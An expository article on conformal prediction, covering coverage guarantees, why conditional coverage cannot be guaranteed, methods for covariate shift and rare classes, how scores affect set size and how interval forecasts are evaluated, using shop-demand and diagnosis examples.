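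Marginal coverage, unlike conditional coverage, allows misses to concentrate in one kind of case. Suppose promotions run on one day in ten, and the shop's interval contains demand on 95% of ordinary days but only 45% of promotion days. Average coverage is the promised 90% (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45%), yet the interval misses on 55% of promotion days, when the shop most needs it. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor whose 95% intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as coverage above 95% among older patients made up for it.

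Vovk found a milder version of the problem in spam filtering. He split 4,601 messages at random into 2,602 for training, 999 for calibration and 1,000 for testing, and repeated this eight times. His 95% sets could contain "email", "spam", both or neither. With a single cut-off, the sets left out the correct label for 3.64% of genuine email and 9.06% of spam. He then calibrated the two labels separately, comparing the label "spam" only with earlier spam and "email" only with earlier email.

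| Average over eight splits | One cut-off | A cut-off for each label |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, all messages | 5.75% | 5.11% |
| Misses, genuine email | 3.64% | 5.10% |
| Misses, spam | 9.06% | 5.15% |
| Sets containing both labels | 0.41% | 1.15% |
| Empty sets | 0.95% | 0.33% |

Calibrating each label separately almost removed the difference in coverage between the labels, but it produced a few more sets that didn't single out one label. A set is empty when every label scores above the cut-off. Empty sets always count as misses, so the guarantee already accounts for them, but they show only that the message is unusual.

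A forecaster can look for hidden groups with low coverage by measuring each group separately and reporting the lowest figure. Angelopoulos and Bates also recommend grouping cases by set size, which doesn't require guessing in advance which features matter. If sets with one illness contain the truth 97% of the time and sets with three only 75%, the three-illness sets are still too small.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every case

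Vovk proved, building on a closely related result by Lei and Wasserman, that no method can usefully guarantee 90% coverage for each patient profile whatever the distribution of the data. The theorem concerns profiles so specific that each has zero probability of recurring, as when X includes continuous measurements such as exact blood values. If the outcome is a label, a method with this guarantee must include each possible label with probability at least 1 − α, so with three illnesses and 90% coverage, the average set contains at least 2.7 of them. If the outcome is a number, the interval must be infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α.

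The proof relies on the fact that data cannot rule out a rare exception. For any profile x and any illness, say C, we can construct a second population that is identical to the real one, except that a small share ε of its patients have exactly the profile x and always have C. The guarantee applies to every population, so in the second one the set for x must include C with probability at least 1 − α. A sample of n patients from the second population contains one of these exceptions with probability at most nε, and otherwise it is indistinguishable from a sample of the real population. So in the real population, the set for x must also include C with probability at least 1 − α − nε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, this probability is at least 1 − α. The same argument works for A, B and any other outcome.

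This is no better than reporting every outcome with probability 90% and an empty set otherwise, without using any information about the patient. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that the result applies to every distribution of this kind, including smooth and simple ones. A method cannot give narrow intervals for well-behaved data and infinite ones only for difficult data, because there is no way to confirm that the data are well behaved. The regression interval avoids the theorem only by assuming a straight-line model, which rules out an isolated exception at x.

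Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would help, requiring coverage of 1 − α only in subgroups that make up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to raise the marginal coverage to 1 − αδ. Even if all the misses fell in one subgroup of share δ, its miss rate would be at most αδ/δ = α. For 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population, this means 99.5% intervals for everyone. Their main theorem is that, when profiles do not recur, no method that meets the requirement can give essentially narrower intervals on average. For the shop, guaranteeing 90% coverage on every possible tenth of its days would mean an interval of 24 to 76 instead of 34 to 66.

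A coverage guarantee for every possible tenth of the population is difficult because it must hold even for the tenth made up of the patients the model gets most wrong, and nobody can identify those patients beforehand.

### Guarantees for chosen groups, and what they cost

Guaranteeing coverage for each of a few groups chosen in advance is much easier. The forecaster sorts the calibration cases by group and finds a separate cut-off for each. The rank argument then applies within each group, so the shop could calibrate promotion days and ordinary days separately. Researchers call the general method Mondrian conformal prediction. The groups can depend on the features, the true label or both.

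Grouping by label is useful when one illness is much more dangerous than the others. If C is meningitis, a separate cut-off for C ensures that at least 90% of patients with meningitis will have it in their set. With a single cut-off, most of these patients' sets could omit meningitis if the illness were rare enough.

Guaranteeing coverage within each group takes more data. For 90% coverage, each group needs at least 9 calibration cases before its cut-off is finite. If the hospital has seen only 8 patients with meningitis, every new patient's set will contain meningitis. A finite cut-off can still be unreliable, because with 9 cases the group's realised coverage has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. Vovk advises against typical groups smaller than about 100. With ten groups, it takes 990 patients, 99 per group, to achieve in each group what 99 patients achieved on average.

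Groups may also overlap, as when a patient is both over 65 and diabetic. Barber and colleagues calculate a cut-off for every listed group that contains the patient and use the largest. They show that the result depends on the richness of the list, measured by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that the groups can divide up in every possible way. If the groups are sets of similar patients, defined as all balls in a space of d measurements, the VC dimension is d + 1. Their intervals are nearly as narrow as the best of the same form when the VC dimension is much smaller than δn/log² n, where n is the number of calibration cases. With 20 measurements the VC dimension is 21, and with δ = 0.1 it takes about 21,000 cases for δn/log² n just to reach 21. This is only a rough indication because the theorem leaves its constants unspecified, but it suggests that guarantees for "patients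 like you" need many calibration cases.

*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes a more flexible version of the same idea. It weights each case by a function h(X) and requires that

E[h(X) × (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0,

where 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is one if the set contains the outcome and zero if it misses. If h is one for diabetics and zero for everyone else, this is exact coverage among diabetics. A function that rises smoothly with age requires that misses not concentrate among the old. Requiring the equation for every possible h would amount to conditional coverage again, so the list of functions has to stay limited.

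Two other approaches can improve conditional coverage without contradicting the impossibility result. Under smoothness assumptions, some methods have conditional coverage that approaches 1 − α as the data grow. A well-chosen score can also bring conditional coverage closer to 1 − α in practice by making intervals wider for harder cases, although the guarantee remains marginal.

### When new cases differ from old ones

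The rank argument fails if the new case is not exchangeable with the calibration cases. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) states that the validity guarantees are then lost. If the shop calibrates in a quiet season and its forecast errors grow by half in a busy one, coverage could fall from 90% to 73%, as in the earlier example, and the interval would not show the drop.

Coverage can fall even when the relation between features and outcomes stays the same. Suppose a hospital's prediction sets contain the true illness for 95% of younger patients and 70% of older ones, and one calibration patient in five is older. Overall coverage is then 90%. At a clinic where half the patients are older, the same rates give 82.5%.

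Weighted conformal prediction can correct for this kind of change, called covariate shift. Older patients are 2.5 times as common at the second clinic as in the calibration data, and younger ones 0.625 times as common, so the forecaster gives the calibration scores these weights. The cut-off is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total, which includes the new patient's own weight. If all weights are equal and n is 99, this is again the 90th smallest score. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (Barber and Tibshirani, 2025) explains the standard and weighted methods in one framework, in which the forecaster learns part of the information about the data and assumes a distribution for the rest. In the standard method, the forecaster can be thought of as knowing the n + 1 cases but not which one is new. Exchangeability makes each case equally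 likely to be the new one, whereas the weighted method makes cases with larger weights more likely to be.

The correction depends on accurate weights, which the forecaster usually has to estimate. It also assumes that older patients at the second clinic resemble older patients at the first. If a new virus changes which symptoms go with which illness, reweighting past patients won't restore coverage. A variant gives recent cases more weight, which helps with gradual change but no longer gives an exact guarantee.

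Online methods instead adjust the cut-off after each outcome. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a rule that sets

next cut-off = current cut-off + η × (miss − α),

where "miss" is one if the last set missed and zero otherwise, and η is the step size. With η = 5 units and α = 0.1, each miss raises the shop's cut-off by 4.5 units and each success lowers it by 0.5. The cut-off therefore stays level only if there is one miss for every nine successes. If scores always lie between 0 and B, the share of misses after T days is within (B + η)/(ηT) of α. For errors of at most 100 units, this is 5.8 percentage points after a year and 2.1 points after 1,000 days.

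This guarantee needs no assumption about how the data arise, and holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. But it applies only to average coverage over the long run. Intervals could be too wide through nine quiet months and too narrow in the busy season and still meet the guarantee. The rule also requires outcomes to be known promptly, which a shop can manage by closing time but a hospital may not for months.

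A forecaster can also test whether the data have stopped being exchangeable. The conformal p-value of a new case is the share of all scores so far, including its own, that are at least as large as its own. If each case is added to the data before the next one is compared, and no scores tie, exchangeability makes these p-values independent and evenly spread. One simple test starts at a total of 1 and multiplies it by 2(1 − p) after each case. If the data are exchangeable, the probability that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Starting from 1, five cases in a row with p = 0.05 would take the total to about 25. This test would detect growing errors but not shrinking ones.

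### What validity means for the other forms

Each prediction set either contains the outcome or doesn't, so a user can count how often it does. A single outcome can't test a variance or an entropy in this way. If the shop forecasts 50 units with a variance of 100 and sells 63, the squared error is 169, which doesn't show whether the variance was right. Over many days, the squared errors divided by the stated variances should average one, but this checks only the average size of the errors, not how often large ones occur. Similarly, one patient's diagnosis can't contradict an entropy of 0.61 bits.

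Angelopoulos and Bates show how to turn a model's stated uncertainty into a set with a coverage guarantee. The score is the size of the forecast error divided by that uncertainty, which may be a standard deviation, the disagreement in an ensemble or any other positive number. If demand follows a bell curve and the standard deviations are right, the cut-off for 90% coverage should be near 1.645. If the cut-off is 2.1 instead, the stated deviations are too small for 1.645 to give 90% coverage, and the interval for a forecast of 50 with a standard deviation of 10 becomes 29 to 71.

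The usual way to test predictive distributions of a number is to record the probability each forecast gave to values at or below the actual outcome, then check whether these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the forecasts are calibrated. For example, daily demand should fall below the forecast's 5% point on 5% of days and below its median on half of them. Like marginal coverage, these rates are averages over all days, so forecasts that ignore the season can still pass.

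Conformal predictive distributions guarantee this kind of calibration by the same ranking argument. The shop sorts the errors from its 99 calibration days, this time keeping their signs, and adds each one to the new forecast. These 99 values divide the number line into 100 gaps, and actual demand is equally likely to fall in any of them, so each gap gets a probability of 1%. If the 5th smallest error is −15 and the 95th is +21, a forecast of 50 has a central 90% interval of 35 to 71, and the shop can read off any other whole percentage the same way. The lowest and highest gaps have no outer limit, so the distribution does not show how large an extreme order might be. The guarantee is still marginal and requires exchangeability.

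Illnesses have no natural order, so this construction does not work for the diagnosis. An analyst can instead test the calibration of diagnoses by grouping patients by the probability the model gave an illness and comparing that probability with the share who had it. If the model gave A a probability of about 88% for 1,000 patients and only 80% had A, the gap is far larger than chance would explain, since the standard error is about 1 point. With 100 patients, the standard error would be about 3 points.

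Full calibration has to be tested on the whole list of probabilities at once, which becomes impractical as the number of labels grows. If the analyst rounds every probability to the nearest 10%, there are 66 possible lists for three illnesses and 92,378 for ten. At 100 patients per list, the test would need 6,600 patients for three illnesses and over 9 million for ten. Checking each label separately, as in the definition that Hullman and colleagues use, takes only 110 comparisons for ten illnesses, but it is a weaker test. Stronger versions that also require calibration within many overlapping groups exist in theory, but Hullman and colleagues judge that they need impractical amounts of data even for a moderately large number of labels. Marginal coverage needs no more calibration cases for a thousand illnesses than for three, because each patient contributes only one score.

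## What makes a valid prediction set narrow or wide

Conformal calibration gives any model the promised marginal coverage, so a poor model produces wide sets instead of low coverage. If the shop's forecast errors are normal with a standard deviation of 10 units, its 90% intervals are about 33 units wide. If the shop instead predicted average demand every day and its errors had a standard deviation of 20 units, calibration would widen the intervals to about 66 units, and they would still contain demand on 90% of days.

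Comparing widths makes sense only when coverage is about equal. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection* (Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues, 2026) reports predictions of diabetes progression from the records of 442 patients, with a target coverage of 80%. A Bayesian model with an unsuitable prior produced credible intervals with an average width of 1.00, but they contained only 49% of outcomes. Ordinary conformal intervals were 1.81 wide and contained 79%.

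The score also affects set size, even if the model stays the same. In another test, Wu and colleagues used one image network to classify photographs unlike those it had been trained on into 200 kinds of object. A standard score gave sets of 123 labels on average, while a score that combined 30 random variants of the network's final layer gave sets averaging 40. Coverage was close to 80% with both scores.

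### Scores for numbers

The simplest score is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|, where f(x) is the forecast for case x. It makes every interval equally wide, whether the shop is forecasting a quiet Monday or the day before a holiday.

The scaled error divides the prediction error by σ(x), the model's estimate of the spread for that case, so a day with four times the estimated spread gets an interval four times as wide.

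A third score uses estimated quantiles. The model predicts a lower end l(x) and an upper end u(x), such as the 5% and 95% points, and the score is the larger of l(x) − y and y − u(x). This is positive when the outcome falls outside the predicted range and negative when it falls inside. Calibration moves both ends outwards by the cut-off, or inwards if the cut-off is negative. If the model predicts 42 to 70 and the cut-off is 3, the interval becomes 39 to 73. The ends can be at different distances from the median, which suits lopsided demand, but the correction is the same number of units in every case.

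A more adaptive score does not always give narrower intervals. On the diabetes data, the average width was 1.90 with the quantile score and 1.81 with the absolute error. The quantile score's coverage was 2 points higher, and the widths varied by about 0.2 between random splits of the data, so neither score was clearly better.

All three scores produce a single unbroken interval, which is wider than necessary when the outcome has two likely values far apart. The earlier example had 40 units on ordinary days and 60 on equally common match days. With a standard deviation of 2 around each, a central 90% interval runs from 37 to 63 if the shop cannot tell in advance which kind of day it will be. A set of "37 to 43 or 57 to 63" has the same coverage at about half the total length. The forecaster can get such a set by using the predicted density of the outcome as the score and keeping every value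 whose density is high enough.

Wu and colleagues tested this on artificial data with two peaks 4 units apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.4. At a target of 80%, the average length was 4.82 with the absolute error, 4.67 with the quantile score and 2.07 with their density method. An existing density method gave 2.06, so the reduction comes from leaving out the gap between the peaks, not from their way of choosing the threshold.

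### Scores for labels

The earlier diagnosis example used the probability-threshold score, which is one minus the model's probability for the label. With this score, the minimum probability for including a label is the same for every patient.

The cumulative-probability score instead asks how far down the ranking a label comes. Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, give it as

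s(x, y) = total probability of the labels more likely than y + U × p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability of label y for case x, and U is a random number between 0 and 1. For the patient with 88% for A, 10% for B and 2% for C, suppose the cut-off is 0.9. A always enters the set, because its score is at most 0.88. B's score lies between 0.88 and 0.98, so B enters one time in five, and C never does. If the probabilities are right, the set contains the true illness with probability 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.10, which is exactly 90%.

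The two scores distribute coverage differently. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are clear cases, with probabilities of 97% for A, 2% for B and 1% for C, and the other half are unclear, with 40%, 35% and 25%. The results below assume that these probabilities are correct and that both methods aim for exactly 90% coverage overall.

| | Probability threshold | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|
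| Average set size, clear cases | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Average set size, unclear cases | 2.32 | 2.60 |
| Average set size, all patients | 1.66 | 1.76 |
| Coverage, clear cases | 97% | 90% |
| Coverage, unclear cases | 83% | 90% |

The threshold gives smaller sets on average but misses more of the unclear cases. The cumulative score covers both groups equally, but it gives larger sets for unclear cases and an empty set for 7% of the clear ones. Its equal coverage depends on the probabilities being right, so it does not contradict the fact that no method can guarantee conditional coverage for every distribution.

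### Where the narrowest intervals put their misses

The same trade-off arises when forecasting numbers. Suppose the shop makes the same number of forecasts for batteries as for umbrellas. Its forecast errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 unit for batteries and 5 for umbrellas. The shop wants 90% coverage over all forecasts together.

| Method | Battery width | Umbrella width | Average width | Battery coverage | Umbrella coverage |
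|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same width for both | 12.8 | 12.8 | 12.8 | about 100% | 80% |
| Same coverage for both | 3.3 | 16.4 | 9.9 | 90% | 90% |
| Smallest average width | 4.5 | 13.5 | 9.0 | 97.5% | 82.5% |

The absolute error gives the intervals in the first row, which are far too wide for batteries and too narrow for umbrellas. The scaled error gives the intervals in the second row, if the shop knows both standard deviations.

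The second row still doesn't have the smallest average width, because a unit of width adds more coverage for batteries than for umbrellas. At the ends of the 90% intervals, the density is 0.103 per unit for batteries and 0.021 for umbrellas. Moving a little width from umbrellas to batteries therefore gains about five times as much coverage as it loses, and the shop can then trim both intervals. Moving more width stops reducing the average when the densities at the ends are equal, at about 0.032, which gives the third row.

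So minimising the average width moves the misses to the hard cases. In the third row, umbrella forecasts miss about seven times as often as battery forecasts, yet someone who compared the methods only by overall coverage and average width would rank that row's method first.

The effect can be extreme when hard cases are rare. Suppose only one forecast in twenty is for umbrellas, and umbrella errors have a standard deviation of 10. The average width is then smallest, at 3.7 units, if umbrellas get no interval and 94.7% of battery forecasts are covered. Covering 90% of each product's forecasts would require an average width of 4.8 units.

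### Width as the error of a hypothesis test

A conformal set consists of the outcomes left after a statistical test rejects those that would make the data look non-exchangeable. The coverage guarantee limits how often the test rejects the true outcome (a type I error) and so leaves it out of the set. Each false outcome that the test fails to reject (a type II error) stays in the set and makes it larger.

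Tibshirani and colleagues turn the second observation into an equation. Suppose demand always lies between 0 and 200 units, and someone replaces the true figure with a random number from this range. An interval that is 33 units wide on average contains the random number with probability 33/200, or 16.5%, and in those cases the test fails to detect the replacement. In general,

average width = length of the range × type II error.

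The narrowest valid intervals therefore come from the test that most often detects when an outcome has been replaced with a random one. By 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had worked out how to construct such a test by comparing how likely the data are under the two hypotheses. Random replacement makes all outcomes equally likely, so the comparison depends only on 1/p(y | x), where p(y | x) is now the density of outcome y for case x. The best score is therefore 1/p(y | x), and the resulting set contains the outcomes with the highest density.

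The result holds for any sample size, and no method whose coverage is valid for all exchangeable data can achieve a smaller average. Earlier work mostly derived the same score for very large samples, though Tibshirani and colleagues credit two papers from 2023 and 2025 with versions of the finite-sample result.

If errors are normal with a spread σ(x) that varies between cases, ranking outcomes by density is the same as using the score

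(y − f(x))² / (2σ(x)²) + log σ(x).

The first term is equivalent to the scaled error. The second penalises noisy cases whatever the outcome. In the shop's first example, the cut-off is 2.53 and the penalty for umbrellas is log 5, or 1.61, which leaves 0.92 for the error. If the penalty exceeds the cut-off, no outcome can enter the set, which is why the rare, noisy umbrellas got no interval.

Tibshirani and colleagues compared the two scores on 500 simulated cases whose noise grew steadily with one feature. At 90% coverage, the scaled-error intervals were about 12.5% wider on average. The simulation used the true means and spreads, which a forecaster would have to estimate. The theorem also assumes that the forecaster knows the true density, so applying it in practice means modeling the density well. If the noise is normal with the same spread everywhere, the plain absolute error already ranks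 outcomes in the best order.

### Smaller sets as information gain

If a new blood test lets a hospital report smaller sets at the same coverage, the test has presumably provided information. Zhang and Bates make this precise for labels. They penalise a set by

number of labels + (1/λ if the set misses),

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.05, a miss costs as much as 20 extra labels, so it is worth including exactly those labels with a probability of at least 5%. The lowest average penalty that one can achieve serves as a kind of entropy, and the amount by which new data lower it is the information gain.

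Suppose a patient has a 49% chance of having illness A, 49% of B and 2% of C. A blood test will change these chances to either 96%, 2% and 2% or 2%, 96% and 2%, with equal probability. Before the test, the best set is {A, B}, with an average penalty of 2 + 0.02 × 20 = 2.4. After the test, the best set contains only the most likely illness, with an average penalty of 1 + 0.04 × 20 = 1.8. The test lowers the average penalty by 0.6, because removing one label subtracts 1 and the higher chance of a miss adds 0.4.

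Zhang and Bates prove that averaging this gain over all values of λ gives the ordinary mutual information, which for this test is 0.58 in natural-log units, or 0.84 bits. They also prove that the average reduction in conformal set size lies between the gains at two values of λ, the calibrated probability cut-offs with and without the new data, up to error terms for an imperfect model and limited calibration data. Apart from such errors, a degraded version of the same data, such as a blurred scan, cannot shrink the sets more than the original does. Zhang and Bates warn that in practice the errors may make the degraded version look better.

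A prediction set uses one coverage level, while mutual information averages over all λ, so ranking data by how much they shrink the set can give a different order from ranking them by mutual information. Zhang and Bates constructed two features with nearly identical mutual information. One shrank the sets more when the required coverage was above 60%, and the other shrank them more when the required coverage was lower. A hospital that wants smaller 90% sets should measure how much each test shrinks those sets instead of relying on mutual information.

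### Training a model to give small sets

Some researchers train the model, or a small correction layer on top of it, with a penalty for large sets. *Conformal Correction for Efficiency May Be at Odds with Entropy* (2025) reports that this can raise the entropy of the model's predictions as it shrinks the sets.

The opposite happened when training rewarded only correct classification. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, entropy fell from 6.3 to 1.1 bits during training, while the average 90% prediction set grew from 17.3 to 58.6 labels.

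Overconfidence can make prediction sets wide. Suppose a model chooses among 100 labels and always gives its top label a probability of 99.9%, but that label is wrong in 30% of cases. With the cumulative score, 90% coverage then requires a cut-off above 0.999. The other 99 labels share the remaining 0.1%, so the set must include many labels with tiny probabilities, and their ranking may be nearly arbitrary. Flatter predictions could rank the labels more usefully.

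The paper supports the trade-off with a theorem, but the theorem applies only to the cumulative score and gives only an upper bound on set size. The bound includes a term proportional to the number of labels, so it does not show that sets must grow when entropy falls. The experiments are stronger evidence, but they also show that the trade-off depends on the model. On CIFAR-100, flattening predictions with very low entropy initially increased both entropy and set size.

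Low entropy, which the paper treats as desirable, is desirable only if the probabilities are right. A model that assigns 99.9% probability to its answers but is wrong 30% of the time has low entropy because it is overconfident, and raising its entropy would bring its probabilities closer to its actual accuracy. A good blood test lowers entropy and shrinks prediction sets on average because it adds information. The conflict arises when training changes the stated probabilities without adding information.

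The paper's method combines the penalty for large sets with a training loss that discourages overconfidence. With one CIFAR-100 network, the average set had 30.0 labels without correction, 13.3 with an earlier training method and 10.9 with the new one, all at 90% coverage.

### Reporting only the informative sets

A hospital may want to use a prediction set only if it narrows down the diagnosis, and send everyone else for more tests. This lowers the coverage of the sets it uses. Suppose 1,000 patients get 90% sets and 100 of these sets miss the true diagnosis. If 400 patients get {A, B, C}, which contains every possible diagnosis, all 100 misses are among the other 600 patients. The sets the hospital uses therefore have only 83% coverage.

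If a share u of the sets contains every label, all the misses fall among the rest, where coverage is 1 − α/(1 − u). With α = 0.1 and u = 0.8, that is 50%. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (Solomon, Roquain and colleagues, 2026) therefore aims to control the false coverage rate, the expected share of reported sets that miss the true label.

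An existing method, InfoSP, does this by raising the coverage of the sets that remain. If the hospital reports sets for 500 of 1,000 patients, it builds them at 95% instead of 90%. At 95%, at most 50 misses are expected among all 1,000 patients, so even if they all fell among the reported patients, they would be at most 10% of the 500. But some sets become larger at 95% and stop being informative, so the hospital uses the largest k for which at least k patients still have an informative set at miss rate α × k/1,000. When few sets are informative, this requires much higher coverage and therefore larger sets. With k = 50, the coverage would have to be 99.5%.

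Solomon and colleagues instead choose together which patients to report on and which sets to give them. They assign each candidate set C the value

w(C) × P + μ × (P − (1 − α)),

where P is the probability that C contains the true label and w(C) rewards small sets, for example one divided by the number of labels. The number μ acts as a price on low coverage. For each patient they pick the set with the highest value, report it if the value is at least zero, and raise μ until the reported sets miss no more often than allowed.

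They illustrate this with three labels, α = 0.1 and reported sets of one or two labels. A patient with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% gets the single most likely label when μ is below 1/3, the two most likely when μ is between 1/3 and 4, and no report when μ is above 4. A patient with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% always gets a report, because the two most likely labels together reach 95%. Sets with more than 90% coverage offset sets with less, so the repaired guarantee is also an average over the reported patients.

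This calculation assumes the probabilities are correct. When they are only estimates, a calibration step adjusts the rule to keep the guarantee. In experiments, the new methods kept the false coverage rate within its limit, while methods that did not account for the selection exceeded it.

### Rare classes

Small sets and fair coverage across labels conflict most when some labels are very rare, because calibrating each label separately puts any label with fewer than nine calibration cases into every 90% set.

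Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, measured the conflict on photographs of 1,081 plant species. The dataset has thousands of photographs of common plants but only a handful of some species. They compared 90% prediction sets from several methods.

| Method | Average set size | Species covered at most half the time |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for all species | 1.57 | 421 |
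| A cut-off for each species | 780 | 0 |
| Probability divided by frequency | 2.57 | 180 |

The first method failed at least half the time for 39% of species. The second covered every species but would require a user to look through 780 candidates. The counts are approximate because 69% of the species had fewer than ten test photographs. Ding and colleagues found similar overall patterns in a reduced dataset with 100 test photographs per species.

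The method in the last row divides the model's probability for a species by how common the species is. Suppose the model gives a photograph a 60% chance of showing a daisy and a 5% chance of showing a rare orchid. If daisies make up 10% of all photographs and the orchid 0.01%, the ratios are 6 and 500, so the orchid enters the set first. If these probabilities are correct, no other score with the same average set size gives higher coverage when averaged over species, with each species counted equally. The method keeps the 90% marginal guarantee but does not guarantee coverage for any single species.

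Ding and colleagues also tried a weighted average of the first two methods' cut-offs. With 99% of the weight on each species' own cut-off and 1% on the common one, the average set shrank from 780 species to 7.6. Suppose the score is one minus the probability and the common cut-off is 0.8. A species with too few calibration cases has a cut-off of 1, which lets it into every set, but the weighted average lowers this to 0.998. The model must then give the species a probability of at least 0.2%, which excludes most rare species from the sets for most photographs. The guaranteed coverage drops from 90% to 80%, though coverage in the experiments stayed close to 90%.

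The choice between these methods depends on which misses matter. Ding and colleagues gave extra weight to coverage of 33 species at risk of extinction. The prediction sets for photographs of these species then included the correct species more often, while average set size rose slightly and coverage of the other species did not noticeably change. A hospital could give extra weight to meningitis in the same way.

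### Fixing the size first

If a user can consider only a few candidates, the forecaster can fix the size of the set and report the coverage it achieves. When every set has the same size, the forecaster can estimate coverage by counting how often earlier sets contained the true outcome. Suppose a hospital always lists the two most probable illnesses, and the list contained the true one for 960 of 1,000 earlier patients. The estimated coverage is 96%, with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points.

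The count is no longer enough if the size limit itself depends on the calibration data, for example when a shop allows wider sets for periods in which past demand varied more. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Backward Conformal Prediction*, handle this by comparing a label's score with the average score instead of ranking it. They define

E = score of the new case / average score of all n + 1 cases.

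For exchangeable data, E has an expected value of 1 when the new case has its true label. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean 1 reaches 1/α with probability at most α, so the set of labels for which E is below 1/α has coverage of at least 1 − α. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) had already used such ratios in a method where the forecaster first sets a maximum set size, then chooses the smallest α that keeps the set within that limit.

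Suppose the score is minus the natural logarithm of the label's probability and averages 0.4 over a large calibration sample. For the patient with 88% for A, 10% for B and 2% for C, C's score divided by the average is 3.91/0.4, or 9.8. To keep the set to two illnesses, α must be at least 1/9.8, about 10%, which corresponds to 90% coverage. The guarantee is that overall coverage is at least one minus the average α, and it doesn't apply to the individual patient. It is also approximate unless α varies little between cases. Gauthier and colleagues estimate the average α by treating each calibration case in turn as if it were new.

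In their tests on photographs in ten classes, with sets of one to three labels, actual coverage was consistently above the stated bound. The bound tends to be too cautious, as in the example, where the model gives {A, B} a probability of 98%. Liu, Zeng and Wei (2026), in *Improving Backward Conformal Prediction via Non-Conformity Score Transformation*, point out that this is a practical problem. If a hospital automates a diagnosis only when the stated coverage is high enough, an overcautious figure means that doctors review cases that could safely have been automated.

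Markov's inequality is exact only when the quantity is always either zero or 1/α, so Liu and colleagues transform the scores to bring them closer to two values, one for labels within the size limit and one for labels outside it. Under their conditions, the transformation improves the coverage estimate without changing the sets. On common image benchmarks, it reduced the average gap between stated and actual coverage from 4.20 to 1.12 percentage points.

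*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) applies the same idea to models that first identify human-readable concepts in an input and then reason from them. A user can ask for at most five candidate concepts and get a coverage figure that holds on average.

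## Scores that judge coverage and width together

*Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) observes that researchers who propose a new conformal method often report its coverage and its average set size or width. Coverage alone takes no skill to achieve. Suppose demand always lies between 0 and 200 units. A forecaster who knows nothing else about demand can get about 90% coverage by reporting that whole range on nine days in ten, chosen at random, and a single value on the other days.

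The average width of 180 units reveals this trick, but a similar trick can make the average width look better. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two imaginary doctors who estimate recovery times. Past data show that 60% of patients recover within 4 years and 80% within 5. Alice tells every patient "0 to 4 years". Bob tells three patients in four, chosen at random, "0 to 5 years" and tells the rest that they will recover at once. Both doctors have 60% coverage (for Bob, 0.75 × 80%), but Bob's intervals average 3.75 years, compared with 4 for Alice's.

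The trick works when width grows proportionally less than coverage. It fails on the shop's bell curve. If the shop reported a single value on 5% of days, its other intervals would need 94.7% coverage and a width of 38.8 units, so the average width would rise from 32.9 to 36.8. Min and colleagues tested the trick on ten datasets, adding a bias to the outcomes to imitate a badly specified model. The trick reduced the average width of the 90% intervals on nine of the datasets, by up to 5%.

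They also propose measuring how much the interval for the same case varies between runs of the method. This would catch Bob, but not a doctor who chose the unlucky quarter of patients by the last digits of their file numbers, because those patients would get the same useless interval every time.

A score that combines coverage and width can still reward poor coverage. The coverage width-based criterion, which *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2019) uses, multiplies the average width by a factor that grows when coverage falls short of its target. Lower values are better, and a forecaster who always reports a single point gets a perfect score of zero because the width is zero.

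Another simple penalty is λ × width, minus 1 if the interval contains the outcome, where λ is the penalty per unit of width. With λ = 0.02 and a standard deviation of 10 units, the shop's best report is about 38 to 62, which has 76% coverage. If the standard deviation rises to 20, the best report shrinks to a single point, even though demand is now harder to predict. Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018) discuss this problem as Casella's paradox in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*. They point out that the right λ depends on the true distribution, which nobody knows.

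### The interval score

The usual solution is the interval score, which Robert Winkler described in 1972. For an interval from l to u with nominal coverage 1 − α, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) × the distance by which the outcome falls outside.

Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds as much to the score as 20 units of width.

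| | 34 to 66 | 25 to 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Score if demand is 50 | 32 | 50 |
| Score if demand is 70 | 32 + 20 × 4 = 112 | 50 |
| Average score on the shop's bell curve | 41.3 | 50.8 |

The wider interval scores better on the day when demand is 70, but such days are too rare to justify the extra width. Intervals that are too narrow score even worse on average, with 89 for 45 to 55 and 160 for the single value 50. The forecaster who reports 0 to 200 on nine days in ten and 50 on the others averages 196.

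The shop gets the lowest average score by reporting the 5% and 95% quantiles. Raising the upper end of its interval by one unit adds 1 to the score every day and subtracts 20 on days when demand is above the new end. This lowers the average score as long as demand exceeds the upper end more than one day in 20, so the shop should stop at the 95% quantile. By the same reasoning, the lower end belongs at the 5% quantile. For other levels, the ends belong at the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles. The interval score is therefore proper for central intervals, since forecasters minimise it on average by reporting the quantiles they believe in.

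The interval score also changes the ranking in the earlier example of batteries and umbrellas, where the smallest average width came from moving most of the misses to umbrellas.

| Method | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|
| Same width for both | 12.8 | 17.5 |
| Same coverage for both | 9.9 | 12.4 |
| Smallest average width | 9.0 | 13.2 |

All three methods have 90% coverage overall. Giving each product its own 5% and 95% quantiles produces the best score, although the intervals are wider on average than in the last row.

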